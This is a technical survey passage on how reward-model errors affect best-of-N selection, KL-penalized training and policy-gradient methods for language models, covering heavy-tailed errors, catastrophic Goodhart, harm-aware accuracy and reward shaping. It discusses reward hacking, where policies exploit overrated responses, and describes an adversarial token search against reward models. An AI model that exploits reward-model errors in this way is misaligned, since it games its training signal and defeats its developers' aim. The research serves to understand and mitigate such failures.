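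Win rate is a reasonable target where the worst response is merely disappointing, as with poems or casual chat. Where a few failures are far worse than the rest, a developer needs to use expected reward, or at least count the serious failures separately. Both require knowing how much responses differ in quality, which an error rate does not measure.

### Limiting the damage at large N

Both papers propose variants of best-of-N that limit how much more probable any response can become, which stops the risk from growing with the number of samples.

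Sriraman and Block's variant draws N responses and returns a random one from the top $N/M$ by score. No response becomes more than about M times as probable as under the base policy, however large N is, and the loss of win rate is at most of order

$$\mathcal{E}_M(\pi^*\|\pi_0) + M\,\varepsilon_{\text{pw}} + \frac{1}{N}.$$

In the example with one bad response in 1,000, the chance of returning the bad response is at most 2% when $M = 20$, even with a million samples.

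Huang and colleagues' variant, InferenceTimePessimism, raises a response's probability in proportion to how far its score exceeds a cutoff $\lambda$:

$$\pi(y) = \pi_0(y)\,\max\!\left(0,\; \frac{r(y)-\lambda}{\beta}\right).$$

The developer chooses $\beta$, and the algorithm sets $\lambda$ so that the probabilities add up to 1. A larger $\beta$ makes the selection more cautious. With the right $\beta$, the loss of expected true reward matches the limit for all methods up to a constant. The formula uses the scores themselves, so the error margin matters again. With $\beta = 0.005$ and plenty of samples, the variant returns the bad response about 2% of the time if that response scores 1, but every time if it scores 20. A much larger $\beta$ could prevent this, but it would weaken selection among the good responses. In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) argue that the right amount of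 caution depends on the tail of the scores, and they adjust the caution for each prompt.

In Huang and colleagues' experiments, whether their variant beat best-of-N depended on the reward model. They compared best-of-8,192 with their variant on GSM8K, using the language model Mistral-7B as the base policy. With OASST, a small and weak reward model, best-of-N lowered accuracy by 12% relative to the base policy, while the variant raised it by 4%. With the stronger ARMO-RM, best-of-N raised accuracy by 64% and the variant by 53%. The researchers tuned $\beta$ but kept N fixed, which favors their variant, and they report that best-of-N with a well-chosen N performs about as well. All three main tasks have answers that are either right or wrong, so the experiments do not test the case where some errors are far worse than others.

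A cap makes the bad response rarer, but how tight the cap should be depends on how much worse that response is. In the example, $M = 20$ gives a win rate of 95.6%, close to the best this method can reach. If the bad response is worth −0.1, the average true reward is 0.95. If it is worth −100, the average is −1.04, far below the base policy's 0.40 without selection. The developer would then do better with $M = 2$, which lowers the win rate to 75% but raises the average reward to 0.55.

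## What do rare, very large errors do to training with a KL penalty?

In training with a KL penalty, every extra point of error margin multiplies the relative probability of the bad response, so even a very rare response can come to make up most of the policy's output if its score is high enough. In best-of-N, the size of the margin matters only if it changes which response ranks first.

### The policy that training aims for

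Let $\pi_0$ be the base policy and $\beta$ the coefficient of the KL penalty (the $\lambda$ of the first section). For a single prompt, training tries to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0)=\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}.$$

The policy that achieves the maximum is

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z=\sum_y \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

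This follows from writing the objective in terms of $\pi^*$, which gives $\beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$. The KL divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$.

For a misranked pair with error margin $m$, dividing one probability by the other gives

$$\frac{\pi^*(y^-)}{\pi^*(y^+)} = \frac{\pi_0(y^-)}{\pi_0(y^+)}\; e^{m/\beta}.$$

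Suppose the base policy produces a bad response once in a million times, and the reward model scores it $m$ points above all other responses, which have equal scores. With $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy produces it this often:

| Margin | Share of the optimal policy's output |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% |
| 2.5 | 0.0012% |
| 10 | 2.2% |
| 13.8 | 50% |
| 20 | 99.8% |

The largest margins that Afsharrad and colleagues found were roughly 2.5 for their ordinal reward models and 20 for their plain ones. In this example, a margin of 2.5 is harmless, but a margin of 20 ruins the policy. A response with base probability $p$ gets most of the policy's probability once $m/\beta$ exceeds about $\log(1/p)$, which is 13.8 for one in a million.

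The margin $m$ and the penalty coefficient $\beta$ affect how often the trained model produces the overrated response only through their ratio, $m/\beta$. With $\beta = 10$, a response with a margin of 20 appears about seven times in a million. With $\beta = 0.1$, a response with a margin of only 2.5 makes up over 99.99% of the output. Smaller margins therefore don't make the response rarer if the developer lowers $\beta$ in proportion. The quality gap still determines how much harm the response does when it dominates the output.

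The formula describes the best policy under the objective, which training may not reach. If a run draws 1,000 responses to this prompt from the base policy, it has a 0.1% chance of drawing the bad one, and it can't directly reinforce a response it never draws. The policy may still learn to produce the bad response gradually if milder versions of the same fault also score well.

### Why a heavy tail makes high scores cheap

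A real reward model makes errors of many sizes. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, analyze the whole distribution by writing each score as true reward plus an error:

$$r(y) = r^*(y) + X(y).$$

What matters in the analysis is how quickly large errors become rare. A distribution has a heavy tail if

$$\lim_{x\to\infty} e^{sx}\,P(X > x) = \infty \quad\text{for every } s>0,$$

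which means that its tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Power laws and the lognormal distribution have heavy tails. The normal and exponential distributions have light ones.

Kwa and colleagues prove that if scores under the base policy have a heavy tail, some policy achieves an arbitrarily high average score at an arbitrarily small KL cost. The proof picks a high threshold $t$ and moves a share $c/t$ of the output onto responses that score above $t$. This raises the average score by about $c$ or more. The KL cost is roughly

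$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{c/t}{P(\text{score}>t)}.$$

The table shows the KL divergence for $c = 10$ with three kinds of tail: a power law with $P(\text{score}>t)=t^{-3}$, an exponential with $e^{-t}$, and a standard normal.

| Threshold | Share of output moved | KL, power law | KL, exponential | KL, normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 | 5,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.0024 | 10.0 | 500,000 |
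| 10 million | 0.0001% | 0.00003 | 10.0 | 50 million |

Under the power law, more extreme responses are rarer, which raises the KL penalty, but the policy also needs to produce them less often, which lowers it by more. The penalty therefore falls toward zero while the average score stays about 15 points above the base policy's. Under the normal distribution, the same strategy makes the penalty extremely large, and the policy does better by shifting all of its output toward somewhat higher scores.

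The low-KL strategy doesn't improve true quality. In the second row, the policy still behaves like the base policy 99.99% of the time. If the true reward has a light tail, its average can't rise above the base policy's as the KL divergence approaches zero. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. "Catastrophic" means that an enormous score brings no improvement. The responses need not be dangerous, although the argument doesn't rule out that the rare ones are.

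The result for abstract distributions also applies to language models because a model builds its response one token at a time and the reward depends only on the finished text. Any set of probabilities over finished texts therefore corresponds to some policy. Strictly speaking, a model with a limited response length has finitely many possible responses, so their scores have a maximum and cannot be heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues count a distribution as heavy-tailed in practice if its values get large enough and a heavy-tailed curve fits them well.

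### Why light, independent errors do much less harm

With light tails, the optimal policy can improve without limit as $\beta$ falls, provided that true reward has no upper limit and the errors are independent of it. Independence means that knowing how good a response is gives no clue to its error. The reason is that the exponential weight splits into two factors:

$$e^{r(y)/\beta} = e^{r^*(y)/\beta}\times e^{X(y)/\beta}.$$

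The second factor favors responses with large errors, but if error is independent of true reward, these responses are on average no better or worse than others. The average true reward is then exactly what a perfect reward model would give with the same $\beta$. The errors only add KL divergence that doesn't raise true reward. If true reward and error are both normal with a standard deviation of 1, and KL divergence is limited to 8, training with a perfect reward model raises true reward by 4 points, compared with 2.8 for the noisy one.

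Kwa and colleagues prove similar results for a policy that picks at random among responses scoring above a rising threshold, so the problem is not limited to training with a KL penalty. If the errors are independent of true reward and have a sufficiently heavier tail, a very high score almost always comes from one huge error, and the average true reward falls back to the base policy's. They also simulated best-of-N with up to 65,536 samples, in most cases with the standard deviation of true reward set to twice that of the error. With normal errors, true reward kept rising. With moderately heavy-tailed errors, it usually peaked at around 100 or 1,000 samples and then declined. With errors from the extremely heavy-tailed Lévy distribution, selection hardly helped.

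### How often and how severely a policy exploits errors

A limit on KL divergence caps how often a policy can exploit an error, but not how large the error is. With a fixed $\beta$ of 1 and a margin of 20, the one-in-a-million response discussed earlier makes up nearly all of the output. Some developers instead adjust $\beta$ during training to keep the KL divergence near a target. If the target is 0.5, the response can't exceed about 5% of the output, however large its margin. A larger margin then raises the average score without making the response more frequent.

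Kwa and colleagues describe a policy that can change the quality of its ordinary responses, how often it exploits an error, and how large an error it exploits. Suppose it exploits errors of 100,000 points in 1% of its responses, which adds 1,000 points to its average score, while better ordinary responses add 2. Exploiting still larger errors requires more KL divergence, so the policy has to reduce divergence elsewhere. Halving the frequency of exploits would lower the average score by 500 points, while losing all the improvement in quality would lower it by only 2. Kwa and colleagues therefore think quality probably ends up near the base policy's, although they don't prove this.

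The researchers produced the pattern in a small training run. They used a reward model as the true reward and added a heavy-tailed error that grew with the number of times the word "the" appeared. They then trained Pythia 1B, a small open language model, with a KL target of 0.5. Midway through training, the text was still reasonable but used "the" more than usual. Later, the responses consisted largely of "the", and scores passed one billion. The run shows that a KL target doesn't necessarily prevent the problem, but because the researchers added the heavy-tailed error themselves, it doesn't show whether ordinary reward models have such errors.

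### Do real reward models have heavy tails?

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two reward models, an OpenAssistant model with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling 7B-alpha, which were small or medium-sized even by 2024 standards. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 sequences that Llama 2 7B-chat had generated.

One of their tools was the Hill estimator, a standard measure of how heavy a tail is. It takes the $k$ largest values and compares each with the next one down the list:

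$$\hat\xi = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log\frac{x_{(i)}}{x_{(k+1)}}.$$

If the tail follows a power law $x^{-1/\xi}$, the Hill estimate from the $k$ highest scores settles near $\xi$ over a range of $k$. If the estimate keeps drifting as $k$ changes, the data show no sign of a power law. Rescaling the scores does not change the estimate, but shifting their arbitrary zero point does. If the four highest scores are 8, 6, 5 and 4, the estimate from the top three is 0.44. Adding 100 to every score lowers the estimate to 0.02 without changing any ranking or margin.

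Most of the results pointed to light tails. The OpenAssistant model's scores on random tokens were approximately normal, as were Starling's scores on generated text, where the Hill estimate did not settle. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. Their tail was heavier than a normal distribution's, and the Hill estimate was about 0.20 in the far tail but fluctuated elsewhere.

Random sampling rarely reaches extreme scores, so Kwa and colleagues also searched for high-scoring token sequences with Accelerated Coordinate Gradient, a method developed for attacking language models. The best sequence scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for Llama's own text, and its log probability under Llama was about −1,340. A policy that used it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence from Llama of 13.4 and raise its average score by about 0.02 points. Under the takeover rule above, this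 sequence would dominate only if $\beta$ were below about 0.0014.

Because these measurements are of scores, they give only indirect evidence about errors. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors, since heavy-tailed errors would have to be cancelled by a heavy tail in true reward, but they don't show which high scores are wrong. The generated sequences also started from five random tokens instead of real prompts, and 16,000 samples would probably miss a one-in-a-million response. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) adds that Kwa and colleagues didn't fit the standard parametric model for values above a high threshold or test whether its parameters were stable.

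Later work also mostly finds light tails on ordinary text. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) reports that the upper tail of reward scores closely follows a truncated normal curve across prompts and models. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) used six highly ranked reward models to score 10,000 responses to each of a large set of mathematics and coding problems. The paper compared distributions on part of this data, and skewed normal curves generally fitted better than plain normal ones. But a curve fitted to all the scores mostly reflects the bulk of them, so it is weak evidence about the extreme tail.

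### Light tails are not enough if errors depend on quality

Yano and colleagues also compared the scores of correct and incorrect answers, which is closer to measuring errors. Correct answers always had the higher average score, but the scores of incorrect answers varied more in 16 of 18 combinations of reward model and dataset. If both groups' scores are normally distributed, this wider spread means that best-of-N will select incorrect answers once there are enough samples.

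The same thing happens with a KL penalty. Let correct and incorrect answers have average scores $\mu_c$ and $\mu_w$ and variances $\sigma_c^2$ and $\sigma_w^2$. With normal distributions, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of a correct answer by

$$\exp\left(\frac{\mu_c-\mu_w}{\beta} - \frac{\sigma_w^2-\sigma_c^2}{2\beta^2}\right).$$

As $\beta$ falls, the first term helps at first, but the second grows faster. For RAMO, one of the six reward models, on answers by Pythia 12B to competition mathematics problems, the difference in averages was 1.9 points and the difference in variances was 3.2. Suppose these figures held for a single problem that the base policy gets right 10% of the time:

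| $\beta$ | Correct answers under the optimal policy |
|---|---|
| Very large (base policy) | 10% |
| 1.68 | 16% |
| 0.84 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 0.8% |

None of the tails here is heavy, but a weak penalty still makes the policy much worse than no training. The real scores are not exactly normal, so the numbers are only illustrative. Yano and colleagues observed such declines in best-of-N. Among problems where more samples eventually hurt, accuracy with one Skywork reward model fell from 15.7% with 32 samples to 4.9% with 8,192. This decline was not visible in the average over all problems, which rose from 33.5% to 39.5%.

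Kwa and colleagues doubt that errors are independent of quality. They point out that in earlier experiments, true quality fell as policies optimized a reward model harder, which light-tailed, independent errors can't explain. They give an example in which the reward model's errors average zero at every level of quality, but are large and normally distributed for middling responses and absent for very good or very bad ones. The highest scores then go almost entirely to middling responses, so harder optimization stops improving quality.

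El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the tail of the difference between measure and goal determines whether excessive optimization is useless or harmful. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption that error and goal are independent, and shows that the relationship between them matters as well. In one of its examples, large errors tend to occur where the goal is poorly met. Optimization then drives the goal toward zero, and does so faster when the error has a lighter tail.

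### The same rankings with heavier tails

In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a training experiment that comes close to changing the severity of errors while holding their frequency fixed. They raised the absolute value of each adjusted score to the power 6, 8 or 10 and kept its sign. This preserves the order of the scores, so the error rate stays the same, but it stretches the extremes. At the power of 8, an adjusted score of 2 becomes 256, while 0.5 becomes about 0.004.

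They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on the stretched scores, with $\beta = 1$, and measured quality with a stronger reward model. Quality first rose and then collapsed, while the training score generally kept climbing. Ranking accuracy could not have predicted the difference between this result and that of training on the original scores. However, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the tail's shape, because stretching large scores also makes a fixed penalty weaker relative to them.

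Zhang and colleagues also tested the Rényi divergence, an alternative to KL that charges much more for making a rare response common. Its version of order 2 is

$$D_2(\pi\|\pi_0) = \log \sum_y \frac{\pi(y)^2}{\pi_0(y)}.$$

In the power-law example above, moving 0.01% of the output above a threshold of 100,000 adds only 0.0024 to the KL divergence but 16.1 to this measure. With Rényi penalties of order 2 to 10, quality in their experiments typically rose and then leveled off. Part of the benefit may come from a stricter penalty overall, since they used the same coefficient throughout and the Rényi divergence of these orders is never smaller than KL.

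The researchers don't claim that ordinary reward models have heavy tails, and they report that open ones often look light-tailed on familiar prompts. But in a second experiment, they found heavier tails without stretching the scores. They trained a policy to attack a Skywork reward model by feeding it token sequences directly, without the prompt. Under a KL penalty, the distribution of scores developed an inflated upper tail, and a separate reward model's ratings rose and then fell. Light tails on the base policy's text therefore don't guarantee light tails on the text a policy finds during optimization.

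Neither kind of penalty changes the scores. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes KL control as restricting the search to a smaller region around the base policy, where training still optimizes the same faulty score. It also notes that some recent large-scale training uses no KL penalty.

### Setting the caution for each prompt

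The tail can differ from prompt to prompt, so a single level of caution is too high for some prompts and too low for others. Best-of-Tails, a method from Hsu and colleagues, adjusts the caution for each prompt. It works on samples from the base policy and involves no training, but at one end of its range it uses the same exponential weights as the KL-optimal policy.

The method first scales the scores to lie between 0 and 1. It draws N responses and applies a Hill estimator to the distance of the top $K$ scores from the maximum:

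$$\hat\kappa = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log\frac{1-r_{(K+1)}}{1-r_{(i)}}, \qquad \alpha = 1+\frac{\hat\kappa}{\hat\kappa+\kappa_0}.$$

It then returns one of the N responses at random, with probabilities proportional to

$$w(y) = \left[1+(\alpha-1)\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right]^{1/(\alpha-1)}.$$

When $\alpha$ is close to 1, the weights are nearly $e^{r/\beta}$. When $\alpha$ is 2, they are $1 + r/\beta$, which grows far more slowly with $r$. With $\beta = 0.1$, a response scoring 1 is 148 times as likely to be chosen as one scoring 0.5 under the exponential weights, but only 1.8 times as likely under the linear ones.

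Suppose $\kappa_0$ is 0.1 and $K$ is 3. If the four highest scores are 0.98, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.80, $\hat\kappa$ is 1.46 and $\alpha$ is 1.94, so the method is cautious. If they are 0.52, 0.51, 0.505 and 0.50, $\hat\kappa$ is 0.02 and $\alpha$ is 1.19, so it relies heavily on the scores. Hsu and colleagues use "heavy tail" to mean a high concentration of scores near the maximum, because bounded scores can't have a heavy tail in Kwa and colleagues' sense.

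The experiments covered mathematics, multiple-choice science questions and general instructions, with four reward models and up to 1,024 samples. Best-of-N often lost true quality at large N, while the linear weights avoided this but stopped improving early. Best-of-Tails generally matched the better of the two or beat both. On competition mathematics, it beat both with Mistral-7B as the base policy and Gemma-RM as the reward model, but with other combinations it only matched best-of-N or the linear weights.

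The method has no information about which high scores are errors. Yano and colleagues point out that best-of-N can keep improving with heavy-tailed scores if correct answers dominate the tail, in which case caution is unnecessary. In most of their tests, Hsu and colleagues set $\kappa_0$ to the median estimate across prompts, so about half of the prompts get an $\alpha$ above 1.5 regardless of the reward model's quality. They acknowledge that the formula for $\alpha$ is a heuristic and that the Hill estimate is noisy with fewer than 50 samples.

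### What bounding the scores does and doesn't solve

A more direct remedy is to limit the scores themselves, by clipping them or passing them through a function that levels off. If all scores lie within a range of width $B$, no error margin can exceed $B$, and no response can be more than $e^{B/\beta}$ times as probable under the optimal policy as under the base policy. With $B = 5$ and $\beta = 1$, that factor is 148, so the one-in-a-million response stays below 0.015% of the output, whatever its original score.

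The protection depends on $\beta$ as much as on the bound. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.25 brings $B/\beta$ back to 20, and the bad response can again make up most of the optimal policy's output. A bound also does little to limit the effect of errors that are already common. If 1% of the base policy's responses share a fault that earns them 5 points more than the rest, those responses make up 60% of the optimal policy's output at $\beta = 1$.

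Bounding the reward can't correct a wrong ranking either. Bounding it with a smooth function that always increases leaves every ranking error in place. Clipping turns some errors into ties, but it also erases correct distinctions between responses whose rewards are beyond the limit.

Some of those distinctions may be important. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, whose profits have a heavy tail. If its developer clips the rewards, the agent has no incentive to avoid a ruinous loss more than a large one. A language model has the same problem if its scores are clipped at −5 and both a useless script and one that deletes the user's files reach that limit. Training then discourages the second script no more strongly than the first.

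## Which large errors change what policy-gradient training learns?

The KL-optimal policy is the one training would reach with unlimited time. A real run stops after a few passes over the prompts, and what it has learned by then depends on which responses gained probability first. An error's effect on this depends on its margin, how likely the policy is to write the response, and whether the response scores above or below the policy's average.

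### How training moves probability

Policy-gradient methods, the usual kind of reinforcement learning for language models, adjust a response's probability according to how far its score lies above or below a baseline. The simplest baseline is the policy's average score on the prompt, $V$. The difference is the response's advantage:

$$A(y) = r(y) - V, \qquad V = \sum_z \pi(z)\,r(z).$$

Training can reinforce a response only when the policy draws it, so the average push on a response is its probability times its advantage. In the simplest policy, each response $y$ has its own adjustable number $\theta_y$, called a logit, and a probability proportional to $e^{\theta_y}$. For very small training steps, Shang and colleagues derive

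$$\frac{d\theta_y}{dt} = \pi(y)A(y), \qquad \frac{d\pi(y)}{dt} = \pi(y)\Big(\pi(y)A(y) - \sum_z \pi(z)^2A(z)\Big).$$

The second formula accounts for probabilities adding up to 1. A response gains probability only if its logit rises faster than the policy's average logit.

The table applies both formulas to the starting point of one of the paper's experiments, where there are five possible responses. The average score is 0, so each response's advantage equals its score.

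| Response | Probability | Score | Change in logit | Change in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 5% | 1 | +0.05 | −0.004 |
| Mediocre | 50% | 0.8 | +0.40 | +0.133 |
| Bad (three, each) | 15% | −1 | −0.15 | −0.043 |

The best response has the largest advantage but loses probability, because the mediocre response is ten times as likely and its logit therefore rises eight times as fast. In the experiment, the policy first concentrated on the mediocre response and then stagnated, although every score was exactly right.

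### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

Shang and colleagues use these dynamics to sort reward errors by their effect on the true reward. In the example above, suppose the response scoring 0.8 is actually as bad as the bottom three. The scores haven't changed, so training still moves the policy toward it. This error is harmful, but ranking accuracy is 100% because the best response still outscores all the others. If the bad response scored 1.2 instead, it would outscore the best one by 0.2, and nothing in training would push the policy away from it. A score of 21 would lead to the same policy faster.

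Some large-margin errors are harmless. Suppose the policy's average score is 0, and the reward model gives the better of two responses −22 and the worse one −2. The margin is 20, but both scores are below average, so training generally makes both responses less likely. The error is harmful if the better response is the best one available, because training should then make it more likely. A very low score can also affect other responses. For example, if the policy writes the −22 response 5% of the time, that score alone lowers the average by 1.1 points, which raises the advantage of every other response.

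Errors on very improbable responses are also benign, at least for a while. A one-in-a-million response with an advantage of 20 gets a logit push of 0.00002, which is 20,000 times weaker than the push on the mediocre response in the table. The same margin dominated the KL-optimal policy with $\beta = 1$, but that result doesn't account for how long training takes to reach that policy. Shang and colleagues prove that errors on sufficiently rare responses barely change the policy up to a given training time, but the probability below which this holds shrinks exponentially with that time.

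An error is beneficial when it keeps the policy away from a mediocre response. Suppose the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre response in the table a score of −1. The average falls to −0.9, and the best response, now the only one above average, starts gaining probability at a rate of 0.006. A score of −1 only ties the mediocre response with the bad ones, but a slightly lower score would wrongly rank it below them and have almost the same effect. The true reward falls before it rises, because the mediocre response at first loses probability partly to the bad ones.

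### How long can a mediocre response stall training?

Shang and colleagues' main theorem compares training on the true reward with training on scores that wrongly give the mediocre response the lowest value. Let $p$ be the base policy's probability of the best response. The time needed to get close to the best possible true reward is

$$\text{at least } c_1\,p^{-14/13} \text{ with the true reward,} \qquad \text{at most } c_2\,p^{-1} \text{ with the error.}$$

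The difference between the two times can therefore be arbitrarily large if $p$ is small enough. With the true reward, the mediocre response gets almost all of the probability, so the policy has little variety left to learn from and takes a very long time to move away from that response.

If $p$ falls from one in a thousand to one in a million, the theorem's lower bound grows about 1,700-fold and its upper bound 1,000-fold, so the ratio between them grows only about 1.7-fold. The theorem's conditions are also narrow. If the mediocre response has a true reward of 0.8, the base policy must produce it more than 90% of the time. In the experiments, training stalled when the base policy produced it as little as 50% of the time, so the effect probably occurs under broader conditions than the theorem covers.

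The theory assumes a single prompt, a policy far simpler than a neural network, and exact gradients instead of estimates from samples. It also leaves out the KL penalty. Because it keeps all rewards between −1 and 1, it does not directly cover a reward model with occasional errors of 20 points.

The main theorem also treats responses as unrelated, whereas a language model that learns to write one response becomes more likely to write similar ones. Shang and colleagues show that this can reverse the result. If the mediocre response is very similar to the best one, the policy may need to be rewarded for the mediocre response before it can reach the best. If training on the two responses pushes the policy in opposite directions, the stall gets worse. Similarity also means that a fault's rarity protects less against it, since the policy can move toward the fault through milder versions.

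They found stalling in real language models too. They asked Qwen3-1.7B to start its response with a verb and to start each word with the next letter of the alphabet. When each constraint earned half a point, the model learned only the easier one. When it earned a reward only for satisfying both, it learned both in about half of the runs and neither in the rest. For some other pairs of constraints, partial credit worked well.

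### Harm-aware accuracy

Shang and colleagues turned the idea of benign errors into a measure. Harm-aware accuracy ignores a ranking error if the worse response scores below the policy's average score for that prompt, $\bar V(x)$, which they estimate from ten sampled responses. With one rejected response per prompt, it is

$$\text{HAcc} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(x,y^+,y^-)\in S} \mathbf{1}\Big[r(x,y^-) < \max\big\{r(x,y^+),\, \bar V(x)\big\}\Big].$$

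Suppose a reward model gives the better of two responses a score of 1.0 and the worse one 1.5. This pair counts as an error under ordinary accuracy. Under harm-aware accuracy, it does not count as an error if the policy's responses average 2.0, because training would push the policy away from both responses. It does count if a weaker policy's responses average 0.5. Harm-aware accuracy therefore depends on the policy as well as the reward model.

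This measure depends on where the scores lie, but not on how large the error is. With an average of 2.0, a worse response that scores 2.1 and one that scores 22 each count as one error. The measure can also miss an error that matters. If the response scoring 1.0 is the only correct solution to a hard problem, training will suppress it, but no error is counted.

A weighted version gives more weight to pairs that the policy is likely to write, based on each response's average probability per token.

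### Does it predict training results?

Shang and colleagues tested these measures by training four small language models, each with 13 different reward models, on prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. A separate reward model, ArmoRM, supplied the simulated true reward. They used rank correlation to measure how well each kind of accuracy predicted the increase in true reward.

Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the increase better than ordinary accuracy did. Weighting by probability did not help consistently. No correlation reached 0.4, and some were negative. For OLMo-2-1B-SFT, the reported averages give a correlation of about −0.2 between the increase and both ordinary and harm-aware accuracy.

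Developers mostly want to know which reward model to pick, so the next table shows, for each measure, how much of the best available gain in true reward they would lose by picking the reward model with the highest value.

| Policy | Picking by accuracy | Picking by harm-aware accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 25.7% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 17.7% | 0% |
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | 16.0% | 22.4% |
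| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 3.1% | 3.1% |

The differences all come from replacing one reward model with another. Selecting by accuracy always gives Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B, while selecting by harm-aware accuracy gives GRM-Llama3.2-3B for the first three policies, by a lead of only one to four pairs out of 500. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base the two measures are almost the same, probably because this untuned model's own responses score so low that few rejected responses fall below their average.

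Both measures also missed the worst failure. The reward model internlm2-1_8b-reward had 82.8% accuracy, the sixth highest of the 13. Training with it gave OLMo-2-1B-SFT the largest gain of any reward model, 0.281, but lowered the true reward of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct by 1.945. The other twelve reward models raised Llama's true reward by 0.35 to 0.46. A GPT judge preferred the trained Llama model to the original in only 0.9% of comparisons. Harm-aware accuracy for this combination was 85.0%, at least as high as for five reward models that worked well. Shang and colleagues do not report the distribution of the reward model's scores, so it is unclear whether a few large errors or many small ones caused the collapse.

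### How score processing changes the role of the margin

Most training algorithms process the scores before using them, and this can matter as much as the reward model's scale. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), which Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, recommend for language models, draws $K$ responses to a prompt and compares each score with the average of the others:

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\ne i} r_j.$$

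The margin passes through in full, so if the seven other responses average 0, a score of 20 gives an advantage of 20. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) instead subtracts the group's average and divides by its standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_K)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_K)}.$$

The division is the important difference. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) points out that subtracting the group average alone gives the RLOO advantage up to a constant factor.

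Standardizing puts a ceiling on the advantage, because an outlier also inflates the standard deviation. If seven of eight responses have the same score and the eighth scores higher, its advantage is

$$\sqrt{K-1} = \sqrt{7} \approx 2.65,$$

whether it leads by 0.1 or by 20. No response in a group of eight can exceed this. The ceiling is 2.47 if the standard deviation uses $K-1$ in the denominator, as in *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026). Larger groups raise it, to 7.9 for 64 responses.

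The ceiling does not stop an inflated score from changing the advantages of the other responses in the group. Suppose seven ordinary responses score −1.5, −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5, all ranked correctly, and the eighth is a bad response with an inflated score. The table gives the advantages of the bad response and of the best ordinary one. The last column shows the RLOO advantages when each score is first passed through the logistic function $\sigma$.

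| Bad response's score | RLOO: bad / best ordinary | Standardized: bad / best ordinary | Sigmoid, then RLOO: bad / best ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.00 / 1.43 | 1.53 / 1.09 | 0.38 / 0.31 |
| 5 | 5.00 / 1.00 | 2.30 / 0.46 | 0.49 / 0.29 |
| 20 | 20.00 / −1.14 | 2.62 / −0.15 | 0.50 / 0.29 |

When the bad response scores 20, both RLOO and standardization push the policy away from the best ordinary response, because the outlier raises the group's average. Standardization also shrinks the gap between the advantages of the best and worst ordinary responses, from 2.62 when the bad response scores 2 to 0.45 when it scores 20. The sigmoid limits the outlier's score before the average is computed, so the best ordinary response keeps its positive advantage.

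Standardization can also enlarge trivial errors. If seven responses score 2.00 and a bad one scores 2.01, the bad one gets the maximum advantage of 2.65. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), a study of recommendation systems, describes a worst case, rather than a typical outcome, in which one vote out of 40 gets the same advantage as a unanimous vote. With GRPO, the size of a margin matters mainly relative to the spread of scores in the group, and only until the advantage reaches its maximum.

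Dividing by the standard deviation also means the gradient estimate is no longer guaranteed to be unbiased, as *Cord* (2026) notes. RLOO's baseline keeps the estimate unbiased by leaving out the response's own score, as Lambert explains, but the standard deviation includes that score.

Shang and colleagues used RLOO, but they first standardized the scores over each training batch. If a batch contained 32 prompts with four responses each, a single outlier could be at most about 11 standard deviations from the mean. Their results therefore don't show how raw margins would affect training.

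### Clipping and sigmoid transforms

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) clips how much credit an update gets for changing the policy's probabilities, but it doesn't clip the scores. Ahmadian and colleagues found that PPO's clipping applied less than 5% of the time in their runs, so it offers little protection against a large error. Clipping the scores does limit the margin, but the result depends on where the limit is set.

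*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compares several ways of processing reward model scores when training Gemma2-2B with PPO. The paper's own method uses the reward $\sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}})$, where $r$ is the response's score and $r_{\text{ref}}$ is the score of a reference response from the base policy. This is the Bradley-Terry probability that the response beats the reference, so once a response scores far above the reference, a still higher score adds almost no reward. The table shows how often a judge preferred the trained model to the base policy, after adjusting for length.

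| Score processing | Win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1% |
| Standardized with running mean and standard deviation | 0.03% |
| Clipped to one standard deviation around the running mean | 0% |
| Rescaled by running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| Sigmoid of the lead over a reference | 70.8% |

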